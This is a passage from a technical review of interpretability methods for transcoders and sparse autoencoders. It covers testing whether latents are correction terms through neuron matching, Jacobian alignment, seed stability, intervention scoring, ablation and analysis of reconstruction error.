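1. **Active texts.** Draw at least 90 at random from everything that activates the latent, in the kind of text where the explanation will be used. Cut them at random places. Include the model's start-of-text token when computing activations. Without it, Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the published ones, compared with 0.98 with it.
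2. **Inactive texts.** Use as many inactive texts as active ones, half of them random and half chosen because they seem to fit the description. Report the false-alarm rate for each half.
3. **Description.** Ask two explainers for a single phrase, from the strongest examples and from the whole range. Choose the best phrase on one set of texts and score it on another, since choosing and scoring on the same set favours lucky descriptions.
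4. **Baselines.** Repeat the test with shuffled descriptions, and report the best score that a rule can get from text length, position or order alone. Count unreadable replies separately.
5. **Artificial correction terms.** Take three unrelated latents that scored well, pool their active texts, and treat the pool as one latent. Make some pools equal and others 80% from one latent. Run the whole procedure on many such pools and set the pass mark so that few of the equal ones pass. This ties the pass mark to the error the test is meant to catch, with the same explainer and judge.
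6. **Missed texts.** Have a person or a second model look for a shared topic among the active texts that the judge rejected. This is the main protection against small unrelated contexts, and the unequal pools show how well it works.
7. **Repeats.** Run everything again with new texts. If the verdict changes, draw more texts or record the latent as undecided.

A latent that passes is unlikely to be a correction term in the strict sense, because one description fits nearly all of its activity. It may still be unfaithful, or its output may partly cancel the errors of other latents. A latent that fails should count as unexplained until a stronger explainer, longer texts and a description of its output have also failed to explain it. Even then, it may be a faithful copy of a polysemantic neuron rather than a correction term.

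This requires far more judgments than a standard test, but the cost is small for a single graph. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, judging 2,000 texts for each of 55 latents would cost about $6.50, plus the cost of the artificial pools.

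## Comparing latents with the model's own neurons and across training runs

Telling a correction term from a faithful copy of a polysemantic neuron requires comparing the latent with the layer the transcoder imitates. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this in October 2026 for 13 openly available transcoders, trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They also trained their own transcoders to see which latents recur when only the random seed changes. Their work was partly a response to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. If that is right, it raises the question of what a transcoder adds.

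### Matching latents to neurons

A latent has one encoder vector, but each neuron in these models has two input vectors. With input $x$, neuron $i$ computes

$$g_i = w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function close to $g$ for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones. When $g_i$ is large, the input direction that raises the activation fastest is a mixture of the two vectors, with $w_{\text{gate}}$ weighted by $u_i$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ weighted by $g_i$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are about equally large, this mixture points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of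 Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units, each with one encoder direction and one decoder direction.

A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7, with the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance, because in this model's 2,560 dimensions, the closest of 20,480 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with a given latent.

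The table shows how common these neuron-matched latents are about two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of activations averaged over the second half of each model ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in the first half. In attribution graphs, at least 40% of the latents in the last third of the layers are neuron-matched for every transcoder tested except one, which has about 38%. Readers can therefore check many of the late nodes in these graphs directly against a neuron.

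Comparing a latent with a neuron requires both the encoder and decoder cosines. Shabalin and Piotrowski took latents whose decoder closely matched a neuron's (a cosine of at least 0.8) and measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the latent was active. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher if the encoders also matched, but only about 0.61 if the encoder cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5. Latents in the second group write in a similar direction to a neuron but often activate on different inputs. A latent that corrects a badly copied neuron would show this pattern, but so would one that detects a special case the neuron misses.

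A latent that matches no neuron isn't necessarily wrong. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a network to imitate an MLP layer of exactly the same form and width. It left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, yet only 72.6% of the layer's neurons had a match in it. A network one eighth as wide matched 0.9% of the neurons and still left only 15.2% of the variance unexplained.

One of these imitations approximates a neuron that is active on opening brackets by combining neurons for em dashes, for commas and line breaks, and for digits, with no single neuron copying it. The em-dash neuron also helps approximate several other neurons of the original layer. Its weights don't closely match those of any of them, but it reduces the error on all of them. This is close to what a correction term does, except that the em-dash neuron also has a plain meaning.

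### Comparing how the output changes with the input

Matching weights one neuron at a time would miss a latent that correctly combines several neurons. A more general test compares Jacobians, which give the change in each output for a small change in each input. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over the active latents:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

Each term means that moving the input along $e_i$ moves the output along $d_i$. The MLP layer's Jacobian is a similar sum over its neurons. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

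$$\frac{\sum_{r,c} A_{rc}\,B_{rc}}{\sqrt{\sum_{r,c} A_{rc}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{r,c} B_{rc}^2}}$$

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron-matched latents alone, and about 0.05 for all the other latents together. The six transcoders tested this way, all from Google's Gemma Scope collection, behaved similarly in late layers, except that the other latents scored higher in the last few layers, which nobody has explained. Taking as many of the layer's own strongest neurons as there were active latents gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder's.

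A small example suggests that this test doesn't favour neuron-matched latents by design, even though the layer's Jacobian is made of neurons. Suppose two neurons are active, with weights at right angles and of length 1, so that the layer's Jacobian is $d_1e_1^\top + d_2e_2^\top$. A latent that copies the first neuron has an alignment of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. A latent that reads $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and writes $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$ copies neither neuron but has the same alignment. So a latent that combined neurons active at the same time would do as well as a copy, but most of the unmatched latents evidently don't combine neurons in this way.

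We would expect a correction term to have low alignment, because it responds to the input in whatever way cancels the other latents' errors. But the Jacobian only measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. A latent could respond wrongly to those changes and still add the right vector in the right contexts, in which case it would describe what the layer outputs but not how the layer computes it. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger changes, and individual latents could do much better than their group's total of 0.05.

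### Retraining with another seed

If a latent reflects something definite in the layer, it should appear again in a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if its two cosines with some latent in the other run were both above 0.7. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

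| Latents in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron-matched | Both | Matched latents that are stable | Other latents that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

The last two columns differ greatly. Making the dictionary 32 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of stable latents, to 22,000, which is close to the layer's original 20,480 units. In the middle row, stable latents account for only about a fifth of activations, so most activations in that transcoder come from latents that would not reappear in another run.

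The claim that only neuron-matched latents are stable did not hold for a dictionary that used JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Of its 262,144 latents, about 67,000 were stable and only 13,000 were neuron-matched. At least 54,000 were therefore stable without resembling any neuron, more than a quarter of the unmatched latents that were ever active. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these unexplained. The claim shouldn't be applied to most of the 13 public transcoders, because they use JumpReLU.

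The cosine threshold of 0.7 comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Agreement between seeds fell with more latents or a larger $k$ and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, so the activation function seems to matter for SAEs as well as for transcoders.

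### Latents that barely move during training

Some of this instability arises because many encoder vectors stay close to their random starting values. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each trained encoder vector with its starting value. For neuron-matched latents the median cosine was close to zero, so training had replaced their starting directions. For the other latents the median was 0.48, and many had cosines above 0.8.

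This bears on how to read the other tests. Let $c$ be the cosine between a trained encoder and its starting value, and suppose two runs learn exactly the same new direction but each keeps its own random remainder. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the two encoders is about

$$1 - c^2$$

which falls below 0.7 once $c$ exceeds 0.55. Such a latent fails the seed test even if everything it learned is reproducible. By the same reasoning, it can't match a neuron at the 0.7 threshold once $c$ exceeds about 0.71. Shabalin and Piotrowski present the Jacobian, the seeds and the distance from initialisation as three independent pieces of evidence. They are less independent than that, because a leftover random part lowers all three.

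Training may leave the random part in place because the latent matters so little that training hardly changed it, or because the leftover part is harmless when the inputs rarely vary in that direction. To test how much the encoder can vary, Shabalin and Piotrowski started every encoder vector at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. After training, 92% of latents had an encoder cosine above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. With $k$ at 32, FVU rose only from 0.195 to 0.209. Reconstruction training can therefore produce very different encoders with nearly the same error, and much of what an unmatched latent responds to comes from its initialization.

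In the one JumpReLU transcoder whose starting weights were saved, most active latents had moved far from those weights, whether or not they matched a neuron. This fits the larger number of stable latents found with JumpReLU.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for instability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds, and called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Most latents fell near one extreme or the other. They then compared the effects of removing each kind. Because unstable latents fired less often, they removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still affected both the reconstruction and the model's next-token loss much less than removing the stable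 ones.

The unstable latents weren't random, however. Their decoder vectors were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and different runs found nearly the same subspace. Two runs can find the same subspace without sharing any latents. For example, if one run learned four orthogonal latents, another could learn four different directions in the same four-dimensional space, each with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 to each of the first four. Both sets can express the same vectors, but the seed test would find no matches.

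On this account, an unstable latent is one arbitrary axis of a real structure rather than a correction term. The two accounts are hard to distinguish from this evidence alone. All the SAEs learned from the same data, so their errors could also lie in a reproducible subspace, and the latents that correct those errors would then span it.

### Worse reconstruction, better predictions

If some latents only lower reconstruction error, it should be possible to predict the model's output without them. Shabalin and Piotrowski replace the transcoder with the 32 to 128 most active neurons on each token plus one trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this predicts the model's outputs better than transcoders do but reconstructs the layer worse, and the same happened on the other models they tried. Without the linear map, FVU on Gemma 3 4B is above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average, probably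 because this model rescales the output of each MLP layer.

This suggests that some of a transcoder's latents reconstruct parts of the output that later layers hardly use. However, unlike the transcoders it was compared with, the map was trained on KL divergence as well as FVU, so some of its advantage may come from the training objective.

The three transcoders below give a cleaner comparison because they were trained in nearly the same way. All use $k = 32$ and imitate layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In the third, each latent is assigned to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most active.

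| Transcoder | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoders start at neurons | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Latents tied to neurons | 0.221 | 1.15 |

Reconstruction gets worse down the table, while prediction gets slightly better. The differences are small and have no error bars, but they are in the same direction as in the larger comparison.

Even taken at face value, comparing KL divergence with FVU doesn't identify correction terms, because it bears only on whether a latent affects behaviour, not on whether the latent exists to cancel errors. A latent with a clear meaning can lower FVU without changing the predictions if it represents something the layer writes but the model doesn't need for that text. A correction term may affect the predictions a good deal if later layers read the direction it corrects.

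### What transcoders find that neurons don't

Transcoder latents have a clear advantage over neurons on weak activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged sort evaluations with 500 trials per setting and ten excerpts per unit. Neurons did about as well as latents on the strongest activations but did worse when the excerpts were drawn evenly from the whole activation range. A latent matched to a neuron fires on only some of the inputs that activate the neuron, which may be why a latent that copies a neuron can be easier to describe than the neuron itself.

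Bigrams are the best-known case of a concept that transcoders isolate and neurons do not, but the result depends heavily on training. For Gemma 3 4B, about three quarters of the latents chosen for a phrase had that phrase in their top example. For Qwen 3 4B, the share was 2.6% with a plain TopK transcoder and 21.7% with a Matryoshka version, which trains nested groups of latents, though the two had similar AUCs. Two transcoders can therefore detect phrases about equally well even if only one has many latents dedicated to them. Neurons also detect the phrases well, with a mean AUC of 0.988, but no neuron is dedicated to a single phrase. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as sentiment and toxicity, a single neuron usually did better than a single latent. For Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks and latents on 18.

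The colour red shows how an unmatched latent can be faithful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word, the three active neurons respond to "red" and "transparent", to colour words in general, and to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". Gemma Scope's latents simply copy these neurons, including the confusion between red and transparent. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders instead has two latents whose strongest activations are all on the word "red" and whose encoders match no neuron closely. The decoder of one is approximately

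$$0.68\,n_{\text{red/transparent}} + 0.38\,n_{\text{colour}} + 0.15\,n_{\text{rid/rig}} + 0.09\,n_{\text{R}}$$

where each $n$ is a neuron's output direction. This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for the red/transparent neuron alone. The latent seems to keep what the neurons have in common and drop the rest. That is what researchers hoped transcoders would do, and a test that looks for copies of single neurons counts it as a failure. It is one prompt, however, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary.

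Combinations of this kind may be widespread. For each latent in Gemma Scope's transcoder for layer 22, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the neuron with the most similar encoder was among the 128 most active neurons when the latent fired. It was 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Only about an eighth of the active latents are neuron-matched, so the rest must also tend to fire alongside a related neuron. This makes it less likely that most unmatched latents fire on arbitrary mixtures of text. They could still be correcting errors, since a latent that corrects a poor copy of a neuron would also fire alongside that neuron.

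### A layer whose true units are known

In an ordinary model, nobody knows whether neurons are the right units, so a poor match between a latent and a neuron could be due to the neuron. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues avoids this problem because each neuron's contribution is known. On a detection test with 20 texts per neuron, its neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same next-token loss and 0.667 for one of the same width.

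A transcoder with the same number of latents and the same L0 as this layer had a normalised squared error of only 0.01, yet the average cosine between a true neuron and its closest decoder vector was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder could have recovered about 62% of the neurons exactly and missed the others entirely, since the best of 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions would already have a cosine of about 0.24. Alternatively, every latent could be somewhat off. Korznikov and colleagues don't report which is the case, so it's unclear whether a reader could trust most of the latents or none of them fully.

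A transcoder can reconstruct a layer's output almost perfectly while many of its latents differ from the units that produced it. This is the clearest evidence that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee faithful latents, because here a correct set of latents exists and the transcoder could have learned it. The SAE's error was nearly four times the transcoder's, even though every output of this layer is exactly a sum of eight fixed directions, as an SAE assumes. The transcoder stayed ahead at other levels of sparsity and with two other training methods, each with three seeds. This is a small model built to be sparse, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a larger one.

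### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

Seed tests make dictionaries look arbitrary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a fixed set of true features underneath. They assume that a model's representation of a text is a sum of a few "atoms" out of a very long list:

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, usually zero. They prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms still recovers the most common ones, if its sparsity is right and no two atoms always occur together. If $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain atom $i$, with the atoms sorted from common to rare, a well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

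$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms pass.

The theory predicts that many latents of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, at the same 0.7 threshold. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, mostly had no matches across collections, and the share that matched never exceeded 15%.

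These results conflict less with the seed studies than they seem to, because a stable core of common features can grow while its share of the dictionary falls. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, the number of stable latents rises from 9,800 to 22,000 as their share drops from 30% to 2%. That core may not keep growing towards a full list of atoms, since its growth almost stopped between dictionary sizes of 262,144 and about a million latents. Peng and colleagues also tested only SAEs, on vectors for whole texts, where few of the token-level patterns that fill a transcoder would show up.

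In their theory, a polysemantic latent may be a "molecule", several atoms merged because the dictionary is short of space. One latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents is active on data transformation, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. It can be written as a combination of latents from a wider SAE with 131,072 latents, several of which have a single clear meaning, such as the films. This suggests a check for a latent that looks like a correction term. If it splits into clear latents in a wider dictionary, it is probably a molecule, a mixture of real features. If it doesn't split, that is some evidence that it cancels errors, though a wider dictionary of poor quality could give the same result.

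### How readable are the neurons themselves?

The comparisons with neurons would be more useful to readers of attribution graphs if neurons were readable too, and the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (one sign of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

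In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other neurons that cause them and use them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a text, but the test was easy because the texts where the neuron didn't fire were chosen at random.

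That loss figure may not generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, well above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. The number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation listing every neuron that matters would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron were easy to describe.

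Tigges and colleagues seem to disagree with Shabalin and Piotrowski about polysemanticity because they looked at different parts of a neuron's activation range. Goodfire bases its case on roughly the top and bottom 3% of activations, where the sort evaluations also found neurons clear. Neurons are less clear at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found separate clusters for red, for transparency and visibility, and for "redirect" in one neuron's 4,096 strongest activations on a large body of text.

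Polysemanticity may matter less than it sounds when explaining a single prompt. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its role is clear on either prompt. A latent that copied this neuron would fail a detection test and still be a useful node in a graph, whereas a correction term would have no clear role on any prompt.

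### A clear label on an unreliable latent

The different kinds of evidence agree on average. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more of their nine SAEs had higher detection scores, and Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable latents as among unstable ones. This agreement does not always hold for individual latents. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs has a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, well above that SAE's average of 0.72. In a second SAE, trained on the same data in the same order, the latent paired with it had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

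The label accurately predicts when the latent fires, but it doesn't show that the model has a unit for country names in court citations, because another training run produced no such latent. The same doubt applies to bigram latents. By contrast, Gemma Scope's copy of the red/transparent neuron has no single short description, but the layer certainly contains that neuron. In the TopK experiments, about nine in ten such copies reappeared when the seed changed.

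A label alone is not enough to tell whether a latent is a correction term, so the other checks are needed whether the label is good or bad. A latent looks most like a correction term when it has no good description, matches no neuron or small group of neurons, and has a Jacobian unlike the layer's. Instability across training runs adds less evidence than one might expect, because much of it could come from leftover starting weights or an arbitrary choice of axes.

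Checking which of the second SAE's latents are active on the texts that activate the court-citation latent could show which of these explanations applies. If two or three latents divide up the same citations, both runs found the pattern but split it differently. If no latent in the second SAE responds specifically to country names, and that SAE reconstructs the texts just as well, the court-citation latent was one of several ways to lower the error, however well its label fits.

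## Interventions on latents and on the leftover error

The texts that activate a latent show when it is active, but not whether the model uses the latent's output. Researchers test this by changing the latent's activation, letting the rest of the model run, and comparing the model's output with that of a normal run. A latent that tracks court citations perfectly might have no effect on what the model writes about them. A latent with no visible pattern in its activating texts might still make one kind of word more likely.

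### Changing one activation

The layer's output is exactly the sum of the output bias, the latents' contributions and the leftover error. If a researcher changes the activation of latent $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ and holds everything else fixed, the new output is

$$y' = y + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

Ablating the latent means setting $z_i'$ to zero, which subtracts $z_i d_i$. Steering means adding a multiple of $d_i$, often on text where the latent is inactive. Keeping the leftover error in $y$ avoids mixing the effect of the latent with the effect of a poor reconstruction.

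Attribution graphs have a related limitation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that the graphs' error terms come from one input, so the substitute network matches the model only on that input. Changing an early latent would change the true errors in later layers, but the graph's error terms stay fixed. Predictions from the graph therefore need to be checked in the model itself.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a latent is necessary on the texts tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a context. Steering uses only the latent's decoder vector, so two latents with the same decoder vector give identical results when steered equally, even if one is active on text about biology and the other on unrelated scraps of text.

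Ablating one latent can understate its role because several latents may carry the same information, or because the model may recover it at another token (*Many Are My Names*, 2026). *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example using SAE latents in GPT-2 that are each selective for one name, in a task where the model has to predict the right person's name. Ablating one of these latents lowered the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where the latent's name was the correct one, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen such latents ablated at once.

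A latent's average activation is also a poor guide to its effect. A common shortcut estimates the effect of ablation from the activation $z$ times the gradient $g$, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Averaged over prompts, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[zg] = \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$$

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the covariance term was larger than the mean-activation term in 17% to 52% of estimates, depending on the model. Much of a latent's effect can therefore depend on whether it is active on the prompts where the output is sensitive to it.

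### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test whether a latent's effect on the output has a short description. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, they took 40 texts that activate it and cut each off at the first token where the latent is active. They gave an explainer ten of these prompts, each with the tokens whose probability the intervention raised most, and it wrote a description such as "numbers".

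For each of the other 30 prompts, Gemma wrote up to eight tokens normally and up to eight with the latent's activation raised. A second language model then estimated how probable the description $D$ was after reading each text. With $t$ for the normal text and $t'$ for the altered one, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(D\mid t')] - \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(D\mid t)]$$

If "fruits and vegetables" has a probability of 0.2% after the normal text and 1% after the altered text, that pair contributes $\log 5 \approx 1.6$.

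A strong enough intervention can force the model to repeat the same few words, an effect that is easy to describe whatever the latent means. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each latent until the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions reached a fixed value.

In layer 32, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so latents that were hard to describe from the texts that activate them were, on average, a little easier to describe from their effects. The latent for words about reputation is one example. The method works less well in early layers, where nearly all scores were small.

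Paulo and colleagues also scored a random SAE and shuffled descriptions. Both did worse than trained latents with their own descriptions, and random directions had no describable effect even in late layers. An arbitrary direction is therefore unlikely to pass this test, but a correction term's direction points along an error that several contexts share. If that error comes from a feature that the dictionary lacks, steering along it could produce a clear concept, and the latent would pass.

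*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions of a latent based on the texts that activate it with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written with the latent amplified and two with random other latents amplified, and had to pick the set that fitted the description. Descriptions based on activating texts usually predicted better where a latent is active, and those based on promoted tokens predicted its effect better. Combining the two kinds gave the best results for both activity and effect.

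For SAEs on MLP outputs, the judge was right 45–50% of the time at best, compared with about 66% for SAEs on the residual stream and 33% for guessing. Transcoder latents also write to an MLP layer's output, so the MLP result is probably the better guide to how well the judge would do on them.

They also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 latents that had passed both an input test and the output test.

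| How the two descriptions relate | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They match | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

In one case, the latent's function is clear only when the two descriptions are read together. The latent is active on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

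The last group is the most interesting for correction terms. One of its latents is active on "notable locations, organizations, or events" and promotes words about self-reflection and purpose. For such a latent, passing both tests is weak evidence that its description is useful. The input test only requires the latent to be more active on sentences written to fit the description than on neutral ones, so a useless description has at most an even chance of passing. If it also has a one-in-three chance on the output test, it would pass both up to a sixth of the time.

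*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses a check that takes less compute and needs no written description. It compares a latent's actual effect on the model's predictions with the tokens its decoder vector appears to promote. Keeping only the latents where the two agree made steering more successful in two Gemma 2 models. All of these methods were developed on SAEs or neurons, and none of the scores above is for a transcoder.

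### Why a large effect is not enough

Ablating a correction term can have a large effect because it removes a useful correction. Suppose that on legal text the layer writes (2,2). One transcoder latent overshoots and writes (5,2), a correction term writes (−3,0), and the error is zero. Ablating the correction term changes the layer's output from (2,2) to (5,2). If later layers depend on the first direction, the model's behaviour could change a great deal, although the layer never computed (−3,0) as a separate step.

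Ablating latents together reveals more than ablating them one at a time. In the example, ablating the overshooting latent alone moves the output by a distance of 5.4, and ablating the correction term alone moves it by 3. Ablating both moves it by only 2.8, less than either alone, because their contributions partly cancel. For contributions $a$ and $b$,

$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot b$$

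and a negative $a\cdot b$ is a sign of cancellation. A correction term should show it in each of its contexts, perhaps with different partners. Delisle and Tan used a similar idea to show that SAE tiles cancel one another. Cancellation alone doesn't prove that a latent is a correction term, though, because a layer's own neurons can also cancel, and a faithful transcoder would copy that.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating SAE latents chosen for their role in a task lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The control ablations removed the same number of other latents with similar activation frequency and average strength, so the effect is unlikely to come merely from removing latents that activate often or strongly. But the controls weren't matched for how much the latents cancel one another,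 so they don't rule out correction terms as the cause.

A description is more convincing when it predicts an intervention's effect in advance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier meant to recognise people's professions. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rely mainly on gender. A person read the descriptions of the SAE latents involved and picked out those unrelated to profession, which the researchers then ablated. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. If the descriptions had been badly wrong, ablating latents based on them should not have produced this change. The result supports the descriptions as a group, though some individual ones could still be wrong.

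A small effect is just as hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one of the few such tests on transcoders, in which Gemma 2 2B translated words into French, German and Spanish. On some prompts, the researchers could ablate nearly all of the most active latents without changing the model's output. They found groups of latents with a causal role for only seven words, including "dog" and "red". They attribute this partly to the error term, which may carry the information that the latents lack. Attention layers, which a transcoder doesn't replace, could also have carried it.

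### What SAEs leave in the error

Whether training favors correction terms depends partly on what the leftover error contains. If the error were pure noise, no latent could reduce it on new text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of it is predictable. Using publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fit a linear map from the original vector $x$ to the SAE's error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000.

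The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variance explained in most cases. The map's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with $x$, so the map wasn't just correcting for a reconstruction that was too short.

This splits the error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder, and the two behave differently.

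| | Linearly predictable part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| With more latents at the same L0, in middle layers | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Variance left unexplained by a new SAE trained on it | 54% | 59% |
| Explanation scores of the new SAE's latents | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

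To explain this, Engels and colleagues assume that $x$ is a sum of features $f_j$ with strengths $w_j$, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. An SAE that has learned approximate versions of the first $m$ features, $\hat w_j \hat f_j$, leaves the error

$$\varepsilon = \underbrace{\sum_{j>m} w_j f_j}_{\text{missing features}} + \text{dense part} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\le m}\bigl(w_j f_j - \hat w_j \hat f_j\bigr)}_{\text{the SAE's own mistakes}}$$

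They suggest that the predictable part is mostly missing features and the dense part, and that the remainder is mostly the SAE's own mistakes. They tested the method on artificial data made by adding known amounts of noise to an SAE's output. Their estimate of the SAE's own mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to imitate them. However, the method failed on artificial data made from random vectors, so it depends on assumptions about how real features are arranged.

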